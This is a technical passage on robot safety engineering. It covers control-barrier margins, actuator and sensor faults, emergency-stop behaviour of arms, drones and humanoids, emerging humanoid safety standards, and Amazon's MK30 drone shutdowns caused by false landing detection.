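Engineers often treat everything a model leaves out as a disturbance, an unknown push of limited strength that acts while the controller works against it. An impact does not fit this description because it changes the robot's velocity almost at once, by J/m, where J is the impulse (force multiplied by time) and m is the robot's mass.

Suppose a 50-kilogram robot receives an impulse of 25 newton-seconds from behind. If this is a steady push lasting one second, the force is 25 newtons and the robot accelerates at 0.5 m/s². Brakes capable of 4 m/s² can easily cancel that. If it is a blow lasting 5 milliseconds, the force is 5,000 newtons and the acceleration is 100 m/s², 25 times what the brakes can resist. The blow ends long before the 0.1-second delay has passed. If the robot was moving at 2 m/s, the blow reduces h by about 0.33 metres,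 which may put the robot outside its safe set before the filter can respond. A faster computer wouldn't change this, because the brakes are too weak to cancel the blow while it lasts.

The theory can include impacts that designers foresee. Ames and colleagues describe a walking robot with two rules, one for the smooth motion of the swinging leg and another for the sudden change of state when the foot lands:

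x⁺ = Δ(x⁻)

Here x⁻ is the state just before contact and x⁺ is the state just after. The designers can work out Δ because they know which part of the robot will hit what, but an accidental knock can come from any direction at any time. A filter can allow for knocks of up to 25 newton-seconds by keeping an extra 0.33 metres in reserve at 2 m/s, but the robot has to keep that distance at all times, even if no knock ever occurs.

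### Margins for bounded disturbances

Kolathaya and Ames developed a guarantee that weakens gradually as disturbances grow, which they call input-to-state safety. Instead of the set where h ≥ 0, the robot stays in the larger set where

h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0

where ‖d‖ is the largest size of the disturbance, and γ is now a function that is zero at zero and increases with that size. A small disturbance can push the robot slightly out of the safe set, and a large one can push it further.

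In one example, a number x follows ẋ = −x + x²u, where u is the controller's command, and must stay at or below 2. With u = 0, x shrinks towards zero, so doing nothing is safe. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command when x is 2, ẋ becomes −2 + 4 = 2 and x grows without limit. If the controller instead applies u = −x², x cannot exceed 2.25 under the same disturbance.

This is a clear improvement, but 2.25 is still above 2. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) notes that input-to-state safety generally guarantees the enlarged set rather than the original one. To keep a robot out of a person's space, designers therefore have to aim for a smaller set, and they need an upper limit on the disturbance to know how much smaller. For the wheeled robot, allowing for a loss of 2 m/s² in braking means using a = 2 in h. The robot must then keep 1.2 metres away at 2 m/s, or slow to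 about 1.5 m/s if it has only 0.7 metres, on both wet and dry floors.

*Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tests such a margin on TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 metres tall with 33 joints. Its filter assumes that each joint moves at its commanded speed and treats any departure from this as a disturbance. A second controller then computes the motor torques needed to follow the filtered motion and keep the robot balanced. The parameter ε sets the margin, which grows as ε gets smaller.

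In simulation, the researchers increased the mass of every part of the robot by 20% without updating the controller, then commanded both hands to follow circles that passed through the robot's own torso. Without a filter, the left hand went more than 5 centimetres into the torso. A standard barrier filter failed to prevent about half of the collisions, whichever value of α they chose, and so did a filter based on accelerations. With ε = 10, the version with the margin prevented all collisions when α was 30 or less. At higher values of α, the commands jittered near the boundary and collisions returned.

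The team also ran the filter on the real robot, which weighed 102 kilograms rather than the 96 in its model. An operator controlled the robot remotely to move paper cups past a box. With ε = 30, the operator steered the hand towards the box four times, and the filter prevented a collision each time. With ε = 50, the hand entered the forbidden region in all three trials, by up to 8 centimetres. The filter represented the box as a considerably larger sphere, so the hand may not have touched the box itself.

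The experiment shows that a filter with a margin can tolerate errors in mass that make a filter without one fail. It gives little evidence about broken parts, since every motor worked. Lee and colleagues tuned ε rather than measuring the largest disturbance the robot would meet, so a worse disturbance could still make the filter fail. They add that the robot may still lose its balance if the height or friction of the ground differs from what the controller assumes.

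### Planning for a weakened actuator

Losing half a motor's torque changes g(x), the part of the model that describes how commands affect the robot. A fault-tolerant barrier function has a condition that the robot can still satisfy after any fault on a given list. For the braking robot, this means setting a to the deceleration still available after the worst fault on the list. If the list includes complete brake failure and the robot has no other way to stop, the stopping distance v²/(2a) becomes infinite and the only safe speed is zero.

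A less cautious approach is to estimate the fault during operation. Daş and van Wijk (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, do this for systems with unknown parameters in both f and g. Their estimator also bounds its own error, and the filter keeps a larger margin when that bound is larger. They prove that the method keeps the system safe within the actuators' limits, provided that the equations have the right form and only their parameters are unknown. The proof can cover a wheel with less grip than expected, but not the loss of a wheel, which changes the form of the equations.

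The robot also has to stay safe while it learns. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) handles this by setting limits on the difference between the real robot and a reference model. This approach needs those limits before the robot starts to adapt, so it too requires prior knowledge of the possible faults.

Reachability analysis can show in advance when a fault will make failure unavoidable. The usual form, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the failures to find every state from which no sequence of commands can avoid them. For the braking robot at 2 m/s, ignoring the delay, a collision is unavoidable within 0.5 metres of an obstacle on a dry floor and within 1 metre on a wet one. At 0.8 metres, the robot can therefore stop in time only if the floor is dry.

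The calculation quickly becomes too large as the number of state variables grows, but it can be practical for robots with few variables. *Resilient Motion Planning for Free-Flying Space Robots under Actuator Failures* (2026) computes a separate set of recoverable states for each way the actuators might fail, and tests the resulting plans on a platform that moves over an epoxy floor. After one partial failure, the robot returned to its planned path even though the uneven floor had pushed it off course. At the moment chosen for a complete failure, the robot was already on a suitable course, but an earlier failure would have left it drifting along a line that missed the target. A planner can keep such vulnerable periods short, usually by choosing a less direct route.

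### Switching to a verified backup

Designers of complicated machines can avoid computing the whole safe set by giving the machine one dependable manoeuvre. The filter repeatedly simulates what would happen if the machine began that manoeuvre now. If the simulated path stays within the limits and ends in a state the machine can maintain, the current state is safe.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this approach on a modified F-16 fighter jet in September 2024. The backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. As the aircraft approached a limit on altitude or position, the system gradually mixed the pilot's commands with those for the turn. Over 14 test scenarios, pilots tried to break the limits, in one case by banking hard towards forbidden airspace. The aircraft stayed within its altitude and position limits each time.

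Singletary and colleagues report that the system kept to the safety constraints in every test, but their plots show small exceptions. When a pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured acceleration exceeded the 4 g limit by a fraction of a g. The filter had capped the commanded acceleration, and its simple model of the actuators predicted that the aircraft would never exceed the command, but the real actuators were more complicated. The researchers could have prevented the overshoots with an extra margin or a better model, though the overshoots did no harm here. They state that the safety assurance depends on the choice of model, and their model treated the jet as a point mass and ignored wind.

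The protection also had drawbacks for the pilots. The system intervened fairly early near the altitude floor, and the aircraft bobbed up and down when a pilot kept pushing against a limit. The researchers could have reduced the bobbing by giving the backup more control, but they chose to leave more control with the pilot.

Errors in the estimated state can also make the simulation inaccurate. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) handles them by keeping the estimate inside a smaller set, chosen so that the true state must be safe whenever the estimate is in that set. This works for errors up to a known size.

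A backup manoeuvre protects against a physical failure only if it still works after the failure. The F-16's backup turn needs the same control surfaces as its normal flight. A ground robot's backup is usually to brake, and a wet floor weakens that braking as much as it weakens an ordinary stop. Verifying the backup in advance does not prevent a single failure from affecting both it and normal operation.

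### Filters that learn what is dangerous

Engineers can write an exact formula for distance, but writing one for "do not knock over the vase while moving the tray" is much harder. Some researchers therefore train safety filters on examples. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) describes filters that learn to recognise danger in camera images but enforce only the rule they were trained on. AnySafe, from 2025, loosens this restriction by letting the user supply an image of what to avoid.

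Their own filter accepts a rule written as an ordinary sentence. From the scene, the rule and a proposed action, a neural network called a critic estimates how close the robot would come to breaking the rule if it took that action and then behaved as safely as it could. If the estimate leaves more than a small margin of safety, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the filter tries several alternatives and picks the acceptable one closest to the original. In simulated pick-and-place, table-wiping and block-stacking tasks, the filter reduced violations and worked partially on rules that were not in its training.

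A learned filter replaces the calculation of reachable states with a critic's estimate of the result. The margin is meant to absorb the critic's errors, but no one has proved that it is large enough. Kim would not call such a system safe based on trials alone, since a system that succeeds a million times can still fail on the next attempt. Kim is right that trials cannot prove safety, but a proved filter does not protect the vase if its model leaves the vase out, and a learned filter may do better.

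In one set of tests, a four-legged robot inferred rules from what its cameras saw and then enforced them with a filter. According to Tsai and colleagues, the failures that remained in 30 trials came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary. None came from failing to enforce a correct boundary, so better mathematics in the filter would not have prevented these failures.

### Detecting when the model is wrong

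A robot can also check its model as it moves, by comparing each prediction with what its sensors measure next. Engineers call software that does this a monitor. Some hope that monitors can close the gap between proof and reality, because the robot would only have to detect when its model had become false and then do something safe, instead of needing a model that is always true.

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) provides a statistical tool for part of this task. Its filter works in discrete steps and permits a command u only if

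h(f̂(x, u)) − c ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

where f̂ is the model's prediction of the next state, γ is a number between 0 and 1, and c is a margin for error. At each step, the difference between the model and the real robot produces what the paper calls a barrier loss. If the loss is no larger than c, the real robot satisfies the original condition. Engineers can therefore use data from operation to judge whether c is large enough, and the statistics remain valid even if they look at the results repeatedly.

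A monitor could correctly and quickly detect that the robot on the wet floor is braking too weakly, but still be too late to prevent a collision. The robot is 0.5 metres from the person when its brakes begin to act. A tenth of a second later, the monitor finds that the robot's speed is 1.8 m/s instead of the expected 1.6. By then the robot has 0.31 metres left and needs 0.81 to stop, so no command will prevent the collision.

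Finding the problem earlier is difficult because gentle braking works equally well on both floors. If a robot never brakes harder than 1 m/s², its measurements will match its model until somebody steps out of a doorway and it has to brake at 4 m/s². The robot could make a hard test stop in an empty corridor, but that would interrupt its work and test only one stretch of floor. The monitor also depends on its sensors, and if the wheels lock and slide, sensors on the wheels will show that the robot has stopped while it is still moving.

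Monitors are much better suited to slow changes than to sudden ones. If worn brakes gradually reduce the deceleration from 4 to 3.5 m/s², a monitor that records emergency stops can detect the trend over several weeks. The software can then raise the required distance at 2 m/s from 0.7 to 0.77 metres, well before the weaker braking injures anyone. A monitor can also help with a sudden change if the robot still has enough room to respond when it appears.

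Monitors therefore replace the assumption that the model is correct with the assumption that any error will show up while the robot can still act on it, so they don't fully close the gap. The robot in the corridor can satisfy that assumption cautiously by keeping 1.2 metres away until a hard stop has shown that the floor is dry, and by returning to that distance whenever it reaches a floor it hasn't tested.

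## Failed motors, brakes and power, and when stopping does harm

On the wet floor, the robot's brakes were weaker than its model assumed, but they still responded to the software's commands. A motor, brake or power supply can also fail so that a command no longer produces the movement it should. The software then has to detect the failure from its sensor readings and respond using the hardware that still works. The usual response is to stop, but stopping also requires working hardware, and some robots cause harm by stopping.

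### From command to motion in one joint

Most robot joints use nested control loops. Software for the whole body decides how each joint should move, and a faster controller in the joint adjusts the motor current to produce that movement. The motor turns the next part of the limb through gears, and an encoder measures the angle.

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, give an idea of how fast these loops run. According to *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing Daily interview about the standards, the whole-body calculation may take at most 20 milliseconds, and each joint's control cycle should take no more than 1 millisecond. The robot must also update its posture readings at least 200 times a second, or every 5 milliseconds. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of the motion control section, says that a humanoid with slower updates can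 hardly move.

Detecting a fault takes longer than one update because even a healthy joint lags slightly behind its commands. The software has to tolerate some error to avoid constant false alarms. Suppose it raises an alarm when a robot arm's hand is 1 centimetre from where it should be. If a joint loses power and the hand falls freely, the error reaches 1 centimetre after 45 milliseconds. A tolerance of 1 millimetre would cut that to 14 milliseconds, but the alarm might then go off whenever the arm picked up something heavy.

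The table applies the 1-centimetre tolerance to seven failures. It assumes the runaway joint accelerates the hand at 15 m/s², the locked joint was moving the hand at 0.5 m/s when it locked, and the slipping brake lets the hand sink 2 millimetres a second.

| Failure | What the readings show | Time to detect | Control that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint loses power | the joint sags and its motor draws no current | 45 ms | a brake that closes without power, and the other joints |
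| Joint locks | the angle stops changing and the current rises | 20 ms | the other joints |
| Joint runs away | the joint moves in a way nobody commanded | 37 ms | cutting the motor's power |
| Joint loosens | nothing, if the encoder is on the motor side of the loose part | no detection without another sensor | imprecise movement |
| Joint weakens | the joint lags, but only under heavy loads | at the next heavy load | slow movement with light loads |
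| Brake slips | the angle changes with the brake closed and the motor off | 5 s | the motor, if it still has power |
| Gripper opens | the load on the wrist disappears | 5 ms with a force sensor | none over the falling object |

A runaway joint is the most direct way for a physical failure to defeat a software speed limit. A joint can run away when its encoder comes loose and the controller keeps driving the motor to correct an error that never shrinks. In the example, the hand passes 0.25 m/s, OSHA's limit for a robot with a worker inside its reach, after 17 milliseconds. The whole-body software may not have completed a single cycle by then. When the alarm goes off at 37 milliseconds, the hand is moving at 0.55 m/s. If the robot takes another 50 milliseconds to cut the motor's power, the hand reaches 1.3 m/s and has travelled nearly 6 centimetres. The speed limit works by changing commands,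 and this motor no longer responds to them, so only cutting the power will help.

A joint that locks while moving can stop the arm violently. A hand that goes from 0.5 m/s to rest in 10 milliseconds decelerates at 50 m/s², about five times the acceleration of gravity. If the gripper can hold only twice the weight of its load, the load flies out. An arm with seven joints can still reach many poses after one locks, because placing a hand at a chosen position and angle involves only six quantities. But its software must plan with the joint fixed, since a plan that relies on the locked joint will send the hand to the wrong place.

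### Finding out which part has failed

A robot can detect a fault without identifying it. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots that use AI, defines recoverability as the ability to detect, isolate and compensate for faults while the robot is running. It suggests measuring recoverability by introducing faults and recording how often the robot's fallback routine succeeds and how long it takes.

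Isolating the cause of a fault can be the hardest of these steps. If a robot's hand is 1 centimetre too low, the shoulder motor may be weak, the object in the hand may be heavier than expected, or a person may be leaning on the arm. Adding motor torque is reasonable if the motor is weak or the object is heavy, but it would push harder against a person. A force sensor at the wrist can detect a heavy object but not a person pressing on the forearm. Until the software has ruled out a person, adding torque risks hurting someone, while letting the arm go limp could drop a heavy object on someone's foot. Holding still with limited force is often a better temporary response, if the motor is strong enough.

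The software also has to compensate without relying on the faulty part. If a brake slips after the motor has switched off, the software can switch the motor back on to hold the joint. This works only if the fault that caused the stop did not involve the motor or its power supply.

### Sudden and gradual failure

Loss of power, a seized gear or a gripper that lets go can make a working robot dangerous in a fraction of a second. The software has no earlier trend to learn from, so protection has to be in place beforehand, such as a brake that closes by itself or enough distance between the robot and people.

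Motors, brakes and couplings can also deteriorate over months. Continuous industrial work places heavy demands on durability, heat management and component life, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by* (2026). Maintenance staff can replace a worn part before it hurts anyone, but the wear may not show during ordinary operation.

A weakened motor can lose most of its ability to stop a load while losing only a small part of its strength. Suppose a robot's shoulder needs 24 newton-metres of torque to hold a tray still and its motor can produce 40. That leaves 16 newton-metres for stopping the tray on its way down. If wear reduces the maximum by a quarter, to 30, only 6 are left, and the tray travels 2.7 times as far before it stops from the same speed. The arm can still hold the tray and lower it slowly, so most of its log looks normal.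 If gradual wear brings the maximum below 24, the arm suddenly becomes unable to hold the tray.

A daily test could reveal the trend if it used a large enough load. The robot might lift a known weight quickly each morning and record the current and the lag. But a motor that has worked for hours may have to limit its current to avoid heat damage, then recover its full strength overnight. A morning test would miss that weakness, so the robot also needs a test when the motor is warm, or a safety margin based on the torque of a hot motor.

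### Three ways to stop

Engineers can stop a powered machine by cutting the power to its motors at once, by bringing it to rest under control and then cutting the power, or by bringing it to rest and keeping the power on. An immediate cut needs little more than a working switch, so it can stop a motor that no longer follows commands. A controlled stop needs the motors, sensors and software to keep working until the machine is still, and afterward too if the power stays on.

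The results depend heavily on the machine.

| Machine | Cut power at once | Stop, then cut power | Stop and keep power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed arm | brakes close, with a jolt and a small drop | the arm stops smoothly and the brakes hold it | the motors hold the arm, but a new fault could move it |
| Gripper with a load | the load falls if the grip needs power | the load falls after the arm stops, unless the robot puts it down first | the gripper keeps hold while the power lasts |
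| Flying drone | the drone falls | the drone lands, then its rotors stop | the drone hovers until its battery runs low |
| Two-legged robot | the robot falls | the robot sits or kneels, then switches off | the robot stands while its balance control works |

For a fixed arm with good brakes, cutting the power is usually a sound choice. If the brakes take 50 milliseconds to close, an arm in free fall drops about 1.2 centimetres first. Stopping a runaway motor is worth that small drop, though it could hurt someone with a finger under the gripper.

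A gripper needs its own analysis because the arm's brakes don't hold the object. If a spring keeps the fingers closed, they will hold a glass during a power cut. They will also keep hold of a person's hand, so a rescuer needs a way to open them without power. The best design depends on whether the gripper is more likely to drop something dangerous or to trap someone.

A drone has no brake that can hold it in the air. If its motors stop at a height of 10 metres, it hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 14 m/s. Amazon's delivery drones have crashed after their motors shut down in flight. Hovering avoids the fall but uses up the battery. The drone therefore has to move to reach a lasting safe state, and a rule that forbade all movement after a fault would eventually make it crash.

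Some faults leave no good way to stop. A runaway motor needs its power cut immediately, but if the motor is in the knee of a walking robot, the leg may then collapse. Leaving the motor on may throw the robot over. The best option could be to cut power to that knee alone and use the other joints to direct the fall away from people.

A general power failure has the same effect as a stop that cuts power immediately, whatever kind of stop the designers intended. They can check a design by asking what would happen if the power failed at each moment of a task. A fixed arm above an empty bench may jolt, but a humanoid on a staircase would fall.

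### Stopping with a full cup

In *Emergency Stopping for Liquid-manipulating Robots*, Hynninen and Kyrki (2026) tested how a stop affects water in an open container. Tsai and colleagues cite the spill figures from this study. A Franka Emika Panda, a seven-jointed arm, carried a cylinder along a looping path. The cylinder was 80 millimetres across and filled with water to a height of 100 millimetres. The researchers triggered an emergency stop after two-thirds of a second, when the arm was moving at about half a metre per second.

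They compared two controllers that tried to slow the container quickly and had the same penalty for jerk, a sudden change in acceleration. Only one modelled the water, treating it as a 21-millimetre pendulum that swings when the container accelerates. This controller planned two seconds ahead, 20 times a second, and tried to keep the water's surface within 5 degrees of its resting angle in the container.

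In the paper's first version, the controller without the water model stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled water, while the one with the model took 0.87 seconds and kept the tilt to 5.3 degrees. The water rose 16 millimetres up the side in the quicker stop and would have risen nearly 4 millimetres in the slower one. Both controllers had the same penalty for jerk, so smooth braking alone did not explain the difference.

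The gentle stop also needs more space. If the deceleration were steady, the robot's arm would travel about 18 centimetres in the quick stop and 21 in the gentle one. If a person's arm is 20 centimetres away, the quick stop avoids contact but may throw coffee over them, while in the gentle stop the cup reaches them at about 0.1 m/s. The light touch may be the better result with scalding coffee, but it would not be if the robot were holding a knife. A robot can avoid both the contact and the spill by starting the gentle stop a few centimetres earlier, so the required separation should depend on what the robot is carrying.

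The controller's benefit depends on its model of the liquid. Hynninen and Kyrki repeated the stop with the model's pendulum length wrong by 50%. When the pendulum was too long, the real water tilted by 8.1 degrees, although their simulation had predicted 5.5. When it was too short, the water tilted by only 1.8 degrees and the stop took 0.99 seconds. In a separate set of simulations, however, errors in either direction increased the tilt by similar amounts, so underestimating the length may not be safer. The method also assumes that the water is level in the container when the stop begins and that the arm can move in any direction while it brakes.

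All these stops need power. If the power fails and the brakes close, the software can no longer control the deceleration to keep the water from spilling. A robot that relies on gentle stopping to avoid burns therefore needs another protection that works without power, such as a lid.

Cancelling the task doesn't remove the problem either. Tsai and colleagues point out that refusing a task does not control movement already under way, and that a robot given a new task may still be holding the drink from the old one. It should secure that drink before starting the new task. They count an unfinished delivery as safe if it ends in a stable state without harm.

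### The energy in a standing humanoid

A person who sees a humanoid standing still may assume that it is safe. A 70-kilogram humanoid with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor has

E = mgh = 70 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 620 joules

of energy to release if it falls. Here m is its mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity and h is the height of its centre of mass. A little of this remains after the fall, because the body has some thickness. If the centre of mass ends up 10 centimetres above the floor, the fall releases about 550 joules.

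A speed limit hardly affects this energy. The new Chinese standards recommend at most 0.5 m/s near people, according to Beijing Daily. At that speed the same robot has about 9 joules of kinetic energy, roughly a seventieth of what it could release by toppling over, so calculating contact energy from walking speed alone would leave out nearly all of the robot's mechanical energy. The limit still helps in an ordinary bump, and slow walking may make a fall less likely.

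Distance limits have a similar weakness. The humanoid in the experiment by Bajrami and colleagues had to halt when a person came within 0.5 metres. If a robot 1.7 metres tall halts at that distance and then loses power, it can fall on the person. A separation rule that accounts for falls has to include the robot's height and the reach of its arms.

A fall gives the software some time to act. A stiff robot pivoting about its feet, with all its mass treated as concentrated at its centre of mass, takes about 1.1 seconds to reach the floor from a lean of 5 degrees. Its whole-body software could run 55 cycles of 20 milliseconds in that time. The software may easily compute a response, but the robot needs working legs, a foothold and clear space for the next step to carry it out. If a hip or knee has failed, the robot may be unable to take the step that would stop the fall.

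### When an emergency stop makes a humanoid collide

A humanoid cannot safely switch off in mid-stride, so its emergency stop has to be another movement. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (Sun, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied when such a movement succeeds. A Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it to another area and released it. Its emergency stop was a neural network trained to bring the robot to an upright stance with both feet on the ground and its arms in a preset position.

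The researchers sampled moments from the task and simulated an emergency stop from each. They counted a stop as safe if the robot reached its final stance without falling or colliding. Of 12,564 moments from 54 simulated runs, 28.7% led to an unsafe stop. They also recorded 33 runs on a physical G1 and simulated stops from 6,820 moments in those runs, and 35.1% of these stops were unsafe. An augmented-reality headset displayed the surroundings around the real robot, so that collisions could happen in the simulation without damaging hardware.

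Predicted risk stayed low while the robot carried the object across the room and rose sharply as it picked the object up or put it down. In a typical unsafe stop, the legs stayed where they were and the upper body hit something as the arms returned to their preset position. The stopping policy had learned to reach a stance from many starting poses but had no information about nearby objects. For this task, freezing the arms or retracting them along the path they had taken might have prevented more collisions than improving the robot's balance.

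The percentages are high partly because they come from one task that includes reaching into a confined space and one choice of final stance. They are not an estimate of how often humanoids have accidents. They show that engineers can't assume an emergency stop is safe just because it works when the robot is standing in the open.

Sun and colleagues then trained a neural network to predict from the robot's current state whether a stop would succeed. Such a monitor could trigger a stop before the robot entered a state from which stopping would fail, or warn against starting a stop that was likely to end in a collision. On five new runs of the physical robot, with the outcome of each stop again simulated, the monitor identified 94.1% of unsafe moments but raised false alarms at 30.0% of safe ones.

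A stricter threshold catches more unsafe moments but also raises more false alarms. In simulation, one setting identified 99.4% of unsafe moments but classed 38% of safe ones as unsafe. The researchers overstate their result when they argue that accuracy above 99% satisfies the risk-reduction requirements of SIL 2, an industrial grade for the reliability of safety functions. The figure describes predictions in simulation, while the protection also depends on the sensors, the computer and the motors that must carry out the stop. The corresponding result on data from the real robot was 94.1%.

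The robot has to reach into the cart to do its job, and stopping often fails while it is reaching. A monitor that blocked this movement would prevent the task. The researchers suggest using the monitor's predictions to improve the stopping policy, or adding a recovery movement that brings the robot to a better position before it stops. Both ideas address the cause of the collisions, though a recovery movement delays the stop and needs working joints.

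### Learned policies with weaker motors

A learned policy is a network trained on examples, so it has no equation in which an engineer can lower the maximum torque. Its response to a damaged motor depends on whether its training included something similar. Developers often train policies in simulations that randomly vary the robot's strength, friction and other properties, hoping that the real robot will fall within the range.

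Sun and colleagues tested their stopping policy and its monitor in this way. They changed the motors' gains, which set how strongly a joint pushes back when it is off target. Low gains make a joint softer, much as a partly weakened motor would. The usual simulation varied the gains by up to 20% in either direction, and one test widened the range for the position gain to 40%. Each condition had about 8,000 test moments.

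| Condition | Unsafe stops | Unsafe moments the monitor identified |
|---|---|---|
| Usual variation | 30.5% | 88.8% |
| Changed motor gains | 30.2–30.3% | 88.0% |
| Higher floor friction | 36.8% | 74.7% |

The changed gains made almost no difference, which is encouraging for moderate wear. The researchers explain that gains mostly affect brief details of the movement, not its overall path. If most unsafe stops happen because an arm swings into an object, a slightly softer arm will usually hit the same object. The small difference may therefore reflect this task more than the policy's ability to handle weak motors. None of these conditions included a motor that was switched off, a locked joint or a broken brake, so the result doesn't extend to sudden failures.

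Higher floor friction did more damage. The humanoid's feet slipped less, so the policy's hard deceleration tipped it over the edges of its soles. For the wheeled robot in the corridor, by contrast, more grip meant a shorter and safer stop.

### Controlled descent

A humanoid that cannot keep its balance for long can lower itself before it falls. Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come*, describes how Agility Robotics' latest humanoid drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner. If kneeling lowers a 70-kilogram robot's centre of mass from 0.9 to 0.5 metres, the energy a fall can release drops from about 620 to 340 joules. A kneeling robot also reaches less far if it topples, and its knees and feet can give it a wider base.

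Kneeling when a person appears is more useful than waiting for a fault, because the legs will probably still work. Once a knee motor has failed, the robot may be unable to lower itself under control. The robot needs enough warning to finish kneeling before the person is within reach, and somewhere to put its load. A robot that knelt whenever someone passed could do little work in a busy room.

A reserve battery could let the robot kneel after a power failure. If kneeling takes 2 seconds and the legs and computer draw 1 kilowatt, the descent uses 2,000 joules, or about 0.6 watt-hours. A phone battery stores many times more energy but could not deliver it that quickly. The reserve therefore needs to supply high power for a short time rather than store a lot of energy. It would not help if the wiring between the battery and the legs had failed.

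*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found a trend towards fault-tolerant control for hardware failures and falls. It also found that researchers were slow to adopt the main safety standards, most of which assume a machine that stays upright without power.

### Standards for robots that need power to stand

The proposal for a new standard on the website of BSI, the British standards body, describes the gap in existing standards. ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of their moving around. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that balance actively, and ISO 13482 does not address robots in industry. None of the three fully covers a humanoid in a factory, although the proposal notes that such machines are already in use.

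The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is a draft titled *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It applies to machines with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers two-legged robots, four-legged robots and wheeled robots that balance. In June 2026 ISO listed the draft at stage 30.20, when a committee begins consultation on it. DIN, the German standards body, lists a parallel European version, begun in January 2026. Manufacturers can use the draft as a guide, but the requirements may still change.

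Once finished, the standard will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It will not cover household robots, robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, or loads that are dangerous in themselves, such as molten metal and acids. A second part will deal with fitting the robots it does cover into particular workplaces, where which stopping posture is safe may depend on whether a cart, staircase or person is nearby.

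International work on how well legged robots move has progressed faster. *中国牵头制定！全球首个腿式机器人国际标准发布* (李, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the first international standard for legged robots had been published. It sets out ways to test their performance on stairs, slopes and obstacles. A robot could do well in these tests and still fall on somebody when its power fails, because good walking performance only shows how a robot behaves while its motors work.

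China is also planning compulsory standards for humanoids, including one for electrical safety and one for mechanical safety. Its industry ministry announced a consultation on the proposals on 2 December 2026 (周 and 张, 2026, *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*). The consultation, open from 3 to 9 December, concerns plans to write the standards, so binding requirements are still some way off. Deployment is planned sooner. Xinhua reports that a government programme launched in June aims to have humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026 and to build the capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units.

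## Sensors and computers that report a false state

A robot with working motors and brakes can still hurt someone if its estimated state is false, because its software then applies a sound safety rule to the wrong situation. The software may respond too late, as when the wheeled robot overestimated its distance from a person. It may also respond when it shouldn't and cause the damage itself, which is how Amazon lost two delivery drones in December 2024.

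### Two drones that shut down in the air

A drone should stop its propellers after landing because spinning blades can injure anyone who approaches. The rule, in the form Jackson requires of a specification, is roughly "whenever the aircraft has landed, do not permit power to the propellers". Amazon's six-propeller MK30 drone detected landings using lidar, which measures distance by timing the echoes of laser pulses.

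Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg article, reports that two MK30 drones shut down in midair at Amazon's test range in Oregon on the morning of 16 December. The first was returning to land after a test delivery when false lidar readings led the software to register a landing at 217 feet (66 metres). The software then cut power to all six propellers, as the rule required. Four minutes later, the second drone shut down 183 feet above the taxiway. Without air resistance, a fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds and ends at about 36 m/s (130 km/h).

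The A320 at Warsaw had the opposite problem, because its software registered the landing too late. Requiring more evidence of a landing makes a shutdown in the air less likely but a late shutdown on the ground more likely. For a drone on an empty pad, a few extra seconds of spinning propellers do very little harm.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated crashes of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones. Its record for one crash, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, lists no injuries and gives the probable cause as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update". The NTSB also told the New York Post that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down", according to DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025).

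Rain's role is in doubt. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to NTSB documents, the update had made rain more likely to confuse the lidar. But FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says that the NTSB's final report found no rain in the area that day. The final report should carry more weight than Bloomberg's earlier account. The sources agree on the false altitude and the software update.

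### The contact switches Amazon removed

The MK30's predecessor, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, metal prongs under the body that push in when the drone touches the ground. According to one of Bloomberg's anonymous sources, the MK27 confirmed a landing only if two of these three sensors agreed. Under that rule, a false lidar reading in the air over Oregon would not have confirmed a landing, because neither switch would have been pressed. Amazon left the switches off the MK30, and three people familiar with the crashes told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented them.

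Amazon called the reporting misleading. Its spokesperson, Kate Kudrna, said it was irresponsible to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. She added that the company had found other ways to do the switches' job and that the MK30 was safer than earlier models. Nobody has flown an MK30 with switches through the same conditions, but if the anonymous source described the vote correctly, a false lidar reading could not have stopped the motors unless a switch had also failed or the update had changed the vote. Claims Journal gives no firm reason for the removal, but notes that the MK30 drops packages from about 13 feet and no longer needs to land in customers' gardens.

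A drone has other ways to check whether it has landed. Even a cheap barometer can detect the difference in air pressure between ground level and 66 metres, which is about 8 hectopascals. The software can also compare the current height reading with earlier ones. A free fall from 66 metres takes 3.7 seconds, so a reading that drops from 66 metres to zero in a tenth of a second must be wrong. An accelerometer alone isn't enough, because it reads 1 g both when the drone hovers and when it stands on the ground.

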